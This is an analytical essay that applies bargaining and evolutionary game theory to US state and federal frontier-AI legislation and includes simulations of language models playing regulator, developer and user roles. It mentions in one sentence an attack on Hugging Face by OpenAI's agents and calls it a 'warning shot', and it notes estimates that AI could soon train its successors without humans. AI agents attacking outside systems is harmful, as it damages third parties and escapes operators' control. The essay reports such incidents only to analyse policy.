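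Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) adds rounds of bargaining, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Suppose a deal loses 5% of its value each round, and the side making the offer can get a share x. The other side could refuse, make the next offer and get x then, which is worth 0.95x now. The first side therefore has to offer 0.95x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − 0.95x, or about 51%. The other side accepts at once, because it can't do better by waiting. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches half and half.

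In Rubinstein's game, an option that a side can take only by ending the talks for good has no effect unless it beats what that side would get by staying. If legislators can get about 50 out of 100 by bargaining, an outside option worth 30 doesn't change their share. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that laboratory bargainers behaved more in line with this than with Nash's formula, which splits the gain over what each side would have without a deal. But state AI laws stay in force while Congress negotiates, so the two sides bargain only over what a deal would add, and Nash's formula suits that case better. A developer's threat to leave the country would fit Rubinstein's game, because leaving would end the talks.

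### When an election is coming

Now suppose an election could raise the legislators' outside option from 30 to 50, because friendlier state governments would pass stricter laws if Congress failed. A federal deal would then add only 30 to the outside options, and the shares would become 35 and 65. Both sides put the chance of this at 60%, and a deal after the election is worth 95% of the same deal today (a discount factor of 0.95). Waiting is worth:

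- to legislators, 0.95 × (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 55) = 57.95
- to industry, 0.95 × (0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 45) = 37.05

Waiting is worth 95 to the two sides combined and a deal today is worth 100, so both should settle now. If they split the 5 points they save equally, industry gets 39.55 and the legislators get 60.45. The legislators therefore gain from the election before anyone has voted, and industry should improve its offer months ahead. If the two sides wait anyway, the example must leave out something that affects their decision.

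| What changes | Waiting is worth to industry | Waiting is worth to legislators | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.05 | 57.95 | 95.00 |
| Legislators put the chance at 90%, industry at 30% | 39.90 | 60.80 | 100.70 |
| Legislators gain an extra 12 from passing the law after winning | 37.05 | 64.79 | 101.84 |

Disagreement between legislators and industry about the election odds can cause delay, but only if it is large. With these numbers, the legislators' estimate of their chance of winning must be at least 53 percentage points above industry's. If the election moved the split by 20 points instead of 10, a difference of about 26 would be enough. Wanting credit for the law can cause delay more easily, since the legislators would wait if passing it under their own majority were worth an extra 9 points to them.

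Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose the legislators think there is a 70% chance that industry's outside option is 20 and a 30% chance that it is 45, perhaps because developers already comply with the strictest state law. If the legislators make one final offer, they can offer industry 45 and be sure of getting 55. Or they can offer it 20, which gets them 80 if industry accepts and 30 if it refuses, an average of 65. So they make the tougher offer, and three times in ten the talks fail even though a deal would have benefited both sides.

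An industry with short foresight considers only today's outside options and offers 55. Legislators who anticipate the election refuse, because waiting is worth 57.95 to them.

The example also leaves out anyone else who can block a law, such as the president. If the president would rather have no law, the other two sides can't divide the 100 points, even if both are willing to compromise.

### California's first bill and its second

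State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing particular precautions beforehand. In August the legislature dropped a planned oversight agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and barred the attorney general from seeking penalties before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener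 said he would also prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts for advice and promised to work with the legislature the next year. Congress passed no comparable law in the meantime. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability.

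If everyone had known what Newsom would sign, the legislature could have passed something like SB 53 in 2024, a year earlier than it did. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of US presidents and Congress, explains why a legislature that doesn't know might risk a veto. Suppose legislators don't know whether the governor would sign a bill of strictness 60 or nothing stricter than 40, and they value a law at its strictness. If he vetoes 60, they pass 40 a year later, which is worth 38 to them today. Sending 60 first is better than settling for 40 if the chance he signs it is above one in eleven, because a veto only delays the weaker law. The governor has a reason to hide his limit, since even one who finds 60 acceptable might veto it to get 40.

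A model in which the legislature doesn't know what the governor will accept fits California better than one with full information. Newsom had voiced worries about SB 1047 but hadn't named terms he would accept, so the legislature made concessions without knowing whether they were enough. Wiener had little reason to weaken the bill in August if, as a rival explanation holds, he wanted a veto to embarrass the governor. By 2025, though, more developers had the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and Newsom might have signed it for that reason even if the legislature had always known what he would accept.

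### Attempts to weaken the states' position

Supporters of federal preemption tried that year to block state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The moratorium would have lowered the legislators' outside option without giving them a federal standard in return. In the example, cutting that option from 30 to 10 would reduce their share from 55 to 45 and raise the other side's from 45 to 55. Legislators who understood this had good reason to vote against the moratorium, although many of the 99 senators had other motives, such as protecting their own states' laws on children's safety.

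The White House then tried to do part of this without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already displaces some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

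The effect on the states was mixed. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Backward induction predicts that a threat can work before anyone carries it out, but Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may have only hastened the change. In Connecticut, the tech trade group CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

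Utah's case is harder to interpret. In February the White House called a frontier AI bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back. The White House won a delay, but ignoring its wishes and losing the bill evidently didn't ruin Fiefia's career.

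### OpenAI builds on the state laws

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting that developers give the government new models for a 30-day review before release. (This was separate from the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month.) A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order hadn't achieved what many companies had hoped, and that states were moving faster than federal preemption. The next day Sam Altman took a new OpenAI plan to Congress. The plan included mandatory review of models and urged Congress to build on existing state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported.

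Bargaining theory predicts a move in this direction. Each new state law gives legislators who want strict rules more of what they want without Congress, and gives companies one more set of rules to follow. If the value of having no deal rises from 30 to 40 for the legislators and falls from 20 to 10 for industry, the gain from a deal is still 50, but the legislators now end up with 65 and industry with 35. Industry should then offer stricter terms for the same national rule. OpenAI may also have noticed that asking for weaker rules had failed, in the Senate by 99 to 1. Its plan came after that defeat, so learning from failure explains the timing at least as well as foresight does. A company that already has to comply with the Illinois law also gives up little when Congress extends similar duties to the whole country.

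People in Washington disagreed that week about whether a deal was close. Altman told Semafor that people seemed to have "a very shared view" of what to focus on. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, answered a question about passing something in 2026 with "It's June." Democratic Representative Ted Lieu said the states would have to act until Congress could. Semafor also reported that many Democrats would rather wait until after the election, when they could claim more of the credit. That is direct evidence for one of the causes of delay in the table, though it comes from reporters' summary and not from legislators on the record.

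### The FRONTIER Act

That week, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said it would give the whole country the protections of the leading states. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described national duties on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, with companies reporting incidents to both federal and state regulators. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected in a letter because they expected the industry to use the three-year freeze in court to get other state measures struck down.

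The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, asked more of developers and less of the states. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties in tiers, all for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit |
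| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also retain a licensed outside verifier with continuous access |

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The summary cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such state laws, but doesn't make clear whether "new" would leave duties already in them untouched.

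Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also saw an improvement, but in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* it still objected to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill.

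The terms thus became stricter over seven weeks. Either a better outside option for the legislators or an ordinary round of comments would explain the change. The sponsors learned from the June draft who would oppose it, and they gave those opponents part of what they asked for. Purser credited feedback on the draft, which supports the explanation based on comments. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because one reason to satisfy the critics was that state lawmakers could keep legislating without Congress.

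### Why Congress did not settle before the election

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July strengthened the case for acting early. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Lori Trahan, Obernolte and Lieu, asked House leaders for immediate action. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), published by Congresswoman Trahan's office, quotes them as calling the recent incidents "warning shots". Three days earlier, Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. WLRN noted that the House was about to leave until after the midterms, and the House left without passing a frontier AI law.

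By the logic of the worked example, this was a waste. Different expectations about the election probably don't explain it. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress, so they expected much the same result as the Democrats did. The two sides might still have disagreed about what a Democratic majority would do.

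The Semafor report supports the credit-claiming explanation, but the September letter is evidence against it, because seven Democrats asked for a law while Republicans still controlled the House and could have shared the credit. The letter is only modest evidence, since the signers risked almost nothing when the House had a few days of work left. It also doesn't show what terms they would have accepted.

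The industry was also divided. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let companies police themselves. A legislator who made a concession to one developer could not count on the other's support.

The president's position may be the simplest explanation. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and at the end of September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies. If he would have vetoed a strict law and Democrats would have rejected a weak one, no deal was possible, so nobody was delaying one. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have misjudged the election or hidden anything. But it is hard to test because Congress never sent him a bill. An industry lobbyist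 quoted by Semafor in June also still thought a law could pass if Trump endorsed it.

### The midterms and the federal floor

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll result is weaker evidence of support for audits than it may seem, because the question didn't separate concerns about frontier safety from concerns about electricity bills, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

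The new majorities can choose which bills come to a vote, but the Senate majority is 4 seats short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. To override a veto, Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. The change in the states was closer to the worked example. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If Congress fails to pass a law, more states can now pass strict laws of their own.

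On 9 November Rep. Ted Lieu asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from each of the 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would not accept a law that stopped states from going further than the federal standard. In December 2025 he had said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". The two statements are compatible, but Lieu asked for more in the later one.

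On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that officials might assign auditors rather than let developers pick their own.

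Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Newsom asked Congress to adopt this framework or treat it as a minimum, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on legislation from January. Becerra's promise matters more, because a governor about to leave office risks little by recommending strict rules. Still, Newsom recommended outside auditors and a shutdown power two years after vetoing a bill that included audits and a required shutdown capability. A bargaining model that holds each side's aims fixed can't explain that change. The summer's incidents may have changed his mind about the danger. CalMatters also notes that he is widely expected to run for president, and voters had just shown that they cared about AI.

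One day after California's announcement, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. The revision also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

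#### What industry gets from a floor

The revision moves in the direction the worked example predicts after an election that strengthens the legislators. But the example assumes that the deal stays worth 100. Suppose 30 of those points come from replacing many state rules with a single one. A federal floor lets states add their own duties, so most of that benefit disappears. If all of it does, the deal is worth 70. After the election, the outside options of 20 and 50 also sum to 70, which leaves nothing to share. Trahan's revision could therefore give the legislators a larger share of the deal while leaving industry no reason to accept it.

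Without industry's support, the bill will probably have a harder time winning Republican votes and the president's signature. The outline alone doesn't show whether Trahan is asking for a floor so that she can trade it away later, or because she needs it to keep the support of Democrats like Lieu, who is drafting a testing and auditing bill with its own floor.

A high floor might restore some of what industry loses, because most states would have little reason to add to a federal standard that matched the strictest state laws. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, suggested something close to this at a 1 December panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. At the same event, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that federal preemption was not an end in itself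 and that the goal was a harmonised national approach. In principle, the two positions leave room for a deal in which industry accepts strict duties in return for near-uniform ones. California could still undermine the deal by passing stricter rules, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective".

None of the three panellists expected such a deal soon. Butler didn't expect a president to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. The parties again agree on the odds of a deal, so optimism on one side is a poor explanation for the delay.

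Waiting may also reduce a deal's value by more than the 5% in the example. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, write that by some estimates AI could start training its own more powerful successors without humans as soon as summer 2027. If waiting reduced the value by 20%, the two sides would together lose 20 points instead of 5, which makes a prompt settlement more attractive to anyone who believes the estimate. Hashim and colleagues think the odds of fast federal action are poor but well above zero. They think the states are more likely to act fast, which in bargaining terms means relying on the outside option.

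Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new members take their seats on 3 January. The bill has a Republican co-author, Nathaniel Moran, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. If Lieu waited a few weeks, he could pass it in a House that his own party controls, so his hurry is evidence against the idea that he is trying to claim credit.

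The new Congress will provide a better test. If Democrats held back mainly to get the credit, they should move quickly in early 2027 and accept terms close to those offered in the autumn. A president who opposes any binding law would block a bill however the two sides divided the gains. If Trump does sign one, its terms on state law will show how much the legislators gained from the election. Wiener, whom San Francisco has just elected to the House, will then have voted on whether California's law survives.

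## Parties that adjust by experience instead of foresight

In the bargaining example, both sides changed their terms because of an election that had not yet happened. Evolutionary game theory models players who can't anticipate what anyone will do next. They see how others in their position are doing and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues have applied this idea to AI regulation in a series of papers.

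### The imitation rule

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, simulate separate populations of users, developers and regulators. At each step, the simulation picks two members of the same population at random, A and B. A then switches to B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

Here f_A and f_B are the average payoffs that A and B get from meeting members of the other populations, and e is approximately 2.718. The strength of selection, β, measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. If β is 0, A copies B half the time regardless of their payoffs. If β is very large, A nearly always copies a better earner and almost never copies a worse one.

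The simulations use a weak β of 0.1. A copies B 52.5% of the time if B earns 1 more than A, and 47.5% of the time if B earns 1 less. Better strategies therefore spread slowly, with frequent reversals. Occasionally a player tries a strategy at random, which can bring back one that has died out.

### Three populations and their payoffs

Each party in the model has two choices. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or do neither. Developers build safely, as the rules require, or unsafely. Regulators pay to enforce the rules or save the money. The model therefore doesn't represent degrees of strictness or safety effort. A "regulator" can also be a private auditor to which a government has delegated enforcement.

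The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts. The values come from the simulations, except the small harm from unsafe AI, which comes from a later paper by some of the same researchers. Building safely lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcing lowers a regulator's by 0.5. An unsafe developer that meets an enforcing regulator loses 1.5. Punishing the developer lowers the regulator's payoff by another 0.5, but the government may give the regulator a reward, here 2, for catching it.

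| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets, no reward | Regulator gets, reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, nobody earns anything, and safe developers and enforcing regulators still pay their 0.5.

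### Why regulators need a reward

Without a reward, a regulator always earns less by enforcing (3.5 or 3) than by not enforcing (4). Enforcement dies out as regulators copy colleagues who have stopped, and developers then earn more by building unsafely. Users stop adopting AI if unsafe AI harms them, but keep adopting it if they still benefit. Raising the fine has no effect because no regulator imposes it.

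With a reward of 2, regulators do better by enforcing against unsafe developers but not against safe ones. If all users adopt, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by building safely when more than a third of regulators enforce.

When regulators and developers adjust by experience, enforcement and safety can rise and fall in a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators gain from catching them, so enforcement spreads and developers switch to building safely. Regulators then have few developers to catch, so enforcement fades and unsafe building returns. Some of the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues followed this cycle. In others, trust never developed, and the populations ended with no adoption, no safety and no enforcement.

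The equations also show that, when everyone adopts, two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce on average over a full cycle. Players with perfect foresight would choose at random in the same proportions in the game's equilibrium, so foresight would remove the swings without changing the average share of safe developers.

Doubling the fine to 3 leaves the average share of safe developers at two thirds and halves average enforcement, because fewer regulators need to enforce the rules to deter developers. Doubling a regulator's gain from catching an unsafe developer, from 1.5 to 3 after subtracting the cost of punishing, raises the average share of safe developers to five sixths. So in this game, a legislature gets more safety by rewarding regulators for enforcement than by raising fines.

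The 2024 preprint also describes a state with full trust, safe developers and no enforcement as stable when unsafe AI is harmful. Its payoffs contradict this, since an unchecked developer earns 0.5 more by building unsafely. But a simulation can stay near that state for a long time because unsafe building spreads slowly while few developers do it.

Public agencies rarely earn money for each violation they find, but a larger budget or a better reputation could have the same effect. Private auditors are harder to reward. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let developers choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition rules out bonuses from the developer for finding problems as well as for approval. An evaluator that finds many problems may also lose customers, which would make its payoffs worse than those in the no-reward column.

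### Users who check before they trust

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see whether a regulator enforces and adopt only if it does, which they call conditional trust. The regulator now receives its basic income of 4 only if users adopt (the income might come from a tax on AI sales). A regulator that doesn't enforce therefore gets nothing, while one that enforces gets 3.5 after an enforcement cost of 0.5, even if every developer is safe. Enforcement is worthwhile even without violations, so the cycle stops. In simulations with this enforcement cost and 100 members in each population, conditional trust led to adoption, safe development and enforcement at every level of reward, whether or not unsafe AI harmed users.

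Conditional trust fails when enforcement costs 5, because a regulator facing safe developers then loses 1 by enforcing and nothing by staying idle. If unsafe AI harms users, trust, safety and enforcement never emerge. If unsafe AI still has some value to them, the cycle returns when the reward is high, but fewer users adopt AI than if they had trusted unconditionally. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, because evaluators compete with developers for computing power and expert staff. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit, which has 36 people, is consistent with that concern.

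Conditional trust also assumes that users give up nothing to learn which regulators do their job. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), by Bashir, Song and colleagues, checking on a developer reduces the user's payoff. The game has no regulator, and unsafe developers face a fixed penalty. Each user meets the same developer ten times, and trusting means checking less often. One type of user checks every time until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, and then checks a quarter of the time.

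In one simulation, developers faced a penalty of 0.1 for being unsafe, while safety cost them 0.5. When checks cost users little, all developers still became safe, because users stopped using unsafe ones. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users adopted without checking, developers exploited this, and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues still recommend both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and low-cost checks. Their result gives a reason for laws that require published safety reports even where enforcement is weak, provided customers can easily understand the reports.

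### Commentators who investigate

Most users rely on journalists, academics and other commentators to do the checking. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds these commentators to its model as a fourth population. A commentator either gives up some payoff to investigate, and is then always right, or guesses and is wrong half the time. Being right improves its reputation, while being wrong lowers its payoff by 1.

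If all users listen, investigating is worthwhile for commentators when its cost is less than half the sum of the reputational gain and that penalty of 1. At a cost of 0.5, any gain is enough, but at a cost of 5, the gain must exceed 9. Commentators need a larger gain when fewer users listen. If only half do, the gain must exceed 1 even at a cost of 0.5.

When commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products, so an unsafe developer earns nothing and a safe one earns 3.5. Developers then build safely without enforcement, and regulators stop enforcing. When commentators investigate regulators instead, the effect is similar to that of conditional trust. It is stable for users to trust, developers to build safely and regulators to enforce if enforcement costs less than the regulator's income from adoption and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

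Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator and let users pay for reports that are right 90% of the time. Of the roughly 1.17 million starting points they tried, 38.6% led to collapse, meaning that AI was unsafe and nobody used it. They also found cycles in which users stop paying for reports once most AI is safe, and unsafe developers then exploit them. In one setting, starting with 50% safe developers led to such a cycle, while starting with 45% led to collapse. Simulated populations that occasionally tried something at random recovered from collapse.

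Laws for frontier AI mostly concern harm to people other than the user, which these models leave out. In the models, users are protected if they reject an unsafe product, but most victims of the disasters that New York's RAISE Act covers might never have used the AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only the immediate user's safety. A developer could have satisfied customers and good press while its AI helps someone build a weapon. The finding that commentators can replace regulators therefore applies better to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice than to the dangers the Act addresses.

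### Language models in the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the three roles of user, developer and regulator to language models. Each game used three copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and lasted one round or ten. The copies couldn't communicate, but each was told the payoffs for every combination of choices. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers ran each game, so it is hard to tell which differences are larger than chance.

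The table compares the one-round results with the predictions of the imitation model.

| Users' trust | Cost of enforcing | Imitation model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.5 or 5 | Unsafe developers and idle regulators in most cases | Mostly no trust, a mix of safe and unsafe developers, regulators often enforce | Similar to GPT-4o at 0.5; trust, safety and enforcement at 5 |
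| Conditional | 0.5 | Trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly as predicted | No trust, unsafe developers, idle regulators |
| Conditional | 5 | No trust if unsafe AI is harmful, otherwise cycles | More trust and compliance than predicted | No trust, unsafe developers, idle regulators |

The two language models responded to conditional trust in opposite ways. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but then did so less and less, while its users showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

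Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a short personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator. They did this in one-round games with conditional trust, harmful unsafe AI and an enforcement cost of 0.5, where the imitation model predicts that everyone cooperates. With most personalities, both language models mainly produced games in which users withheld trust, developers built unsafe AI and regulators stayed idle. A one-sentence description was enough to overturn GPT-4o's earlier result, which suggests that the wording of the instructions influenced the choices at least as much as the payoffs did.

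Balabanova and colleagues had the same two language models play their four roles, but only in one-round games. They again did not report the number of runs. Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, as predicted. Regulators mostly failed to enforce, even when commentators were investigating them and the theory predicted enforcement.

The sample prompt published with this experiment has a flaw that may have affected the answers. It lists the lax choice first for the regulator and the developer, and rejecting AI first for the user. But in the payoffs, "Option A" means enforcing, building safely or adopting AI, and the prompt doesn't state which choice is Option A.

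Neither experiment tests whether people or organisations imitate. A language model that plays one round has a table of payoffs and nobody to copy, so its answer must come from reasoning or from patterns in its training. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data about real regulators and companies may explain the departures, but they didn't test this. The results matter more directly to officials who want to use a language model to draft rules or simulate responses to them, because changing the model could reverse the advice.

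GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now old, so their choices are poor evidence of what current models would do. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of either experiment with newer language models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) studies a related problem, in which language models act for two economic agents under a regulator that wants fair or efficient outcomes. It concerns the rules of a market in which AI agents trade or negotiate, not safety rules for developers.

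### How well imitation fits frontier AI

Imitation probably describes users best, because there are many of them, they face similar choices, and they often adopt what seems to work for others. Copying is much less reliable among frontier developers, because there are perhaps a dozen of them.

When no regulator enforces the rules, building safely earns 0.5 less than building unsafely. If one developer builds safely anyway, the imitation rule with β = 0.1 gives about a 1 in 2,900 chance that all the others eventually copy it in a population of 100. In a population of five, the chance is 18%, almost the same as the 20% for a practice that doesn't affect payoffs. The clear patterns in the simulations therefore depend partly on having 100 developers, and luck would decide much of the outcome if there were only five.

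Real regulators and developers also differ too much to copy each other freely. New York's new AI office can't adopt the powers of the European Commission, and a company with a small lead may not be able to adopt the safeguards that one with a large lead can. They often can't see each other's payoffs either. California, New York and Illinois passed similar laws before anyone knew how well the first one worked, so any copying was based on the text of the laws rather than their results.

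Above all, these organisations plan ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI employ people to anticipate what lawmakers will do, and industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress a month before the midterms. Organisations that only copied others would have waited to change their terms until the new Congress had cost someone money. They would also have had little to copy in the negotiations over the FRONTIER Act, because Congress had never passed a comparable law.

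Imitation is more plausible for habits that nobody negotiates, such as how thoroughly companies test their AI models or how closely an agency reads their reports. If the AI Office seldom questions what developers declare, companies that test lightly will do as well as those that test thoroughly, and at lower cost. Staff who move between companies will notice, and testing may become shallower over several years without anyone deciding to test less. A regulator could watch for this by comparing the depth of safety reports from year to year. Models of imitation don't show how often it should check, because their steps don't correspond to months or years.

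A developer that understood the enforcement cycle could profit by starting safety work while enforcement was rare, to be ready when enforcement increased again. As in a level-k model, that developer would be reasoning one step further than the imitators around it. If enough others did the same, the cycle's swings would shrink.

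## Modelling a limited number of reasoning steps

Imitators don't look ahead, while players in an equilibrium predict one another perfectly. Officials and developers are probably somewhere in between. They consider what the other side will do, and perhaps what the other side expects them to do, then stop reasoning. Economists have built several models of players like this, though not for AI rules. The models differ in what makes a player stop and in what the player believes about everyone else.

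### Drafting a rule while developers build

Suppose a legislature settles the text of a bill in the same months that developers settle the design of their next systems, so neither side sees the other's choice in time to react. The more safety developers build in (d), the less the regulator needs to require (r), so it wants r = 80 − 0.5d. Developers want to deliver 80% of what the rule will require, or d = 0.8r. Unlike the regulator in the Stackelberg example, this one still wants a rule once the systems exist, perhaps because the rule will also cover later versions. The numbers are invented.

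If both sides forecast correctly, the regulator sets r = 57.1 and developers build d = 45.7. The level-k model drops the assumption of correct forecasts and starts from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the other side at all. Here level 0 means no rule and no safety effort, so r and d are both zero. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Each player reasons for a fixed number of steps and believes that everyone on the other side stops exactly one step earlier.

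A level-1 regulator expects no safety effort and drafts a rule of 80. A level-2 developer foresees that draft and builds 64. A level-3 regulator foresees the 64 and drafts a rule of 48.

| Level | Effort the regulator expects | Rule it chooses | Rule developers expect | Effort they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 80 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 48 | 38.4 |
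| 5 | 38.4 | 60.8 | 48 | 38.4 |
| Equilibrium | 45.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 45.7 |

The regulator's choices come in pairs, with two successive levels leading to the same choice. A level-1 regulator assumes that developers will build nothing, and a level-2 regulator reaches the same prediction by working out what level-1 developers will do. An extra step of reasoning therefore doesn't always change what a player does. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (2024) shows that k is in general only an upper limit on how far a level-k player reasons, because some players can stop earlier and reach the same choice.

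The rule also overshoots the equilibrium. It is 22.9 points too strict at level 1, 9.1 too lenient at level 3 and 3.7 too strict at level 5. This happens because developers who expect a stricter rule build more, but a regulator that expects more effort demands less. A forecast of a very strict rule therefore leads to a lenient one two levels later. Every two levels, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by the product of the two slopes, −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, so it changes sign and shrinks to 40% of what it was.

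Level-k models go back to guessing games like the one Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each player wants to go lower if the others do, so players at successive levels of reasoning approach the equilibrium of zero without overshooting it. Starting from 50, they choose 33, 22 and 15.

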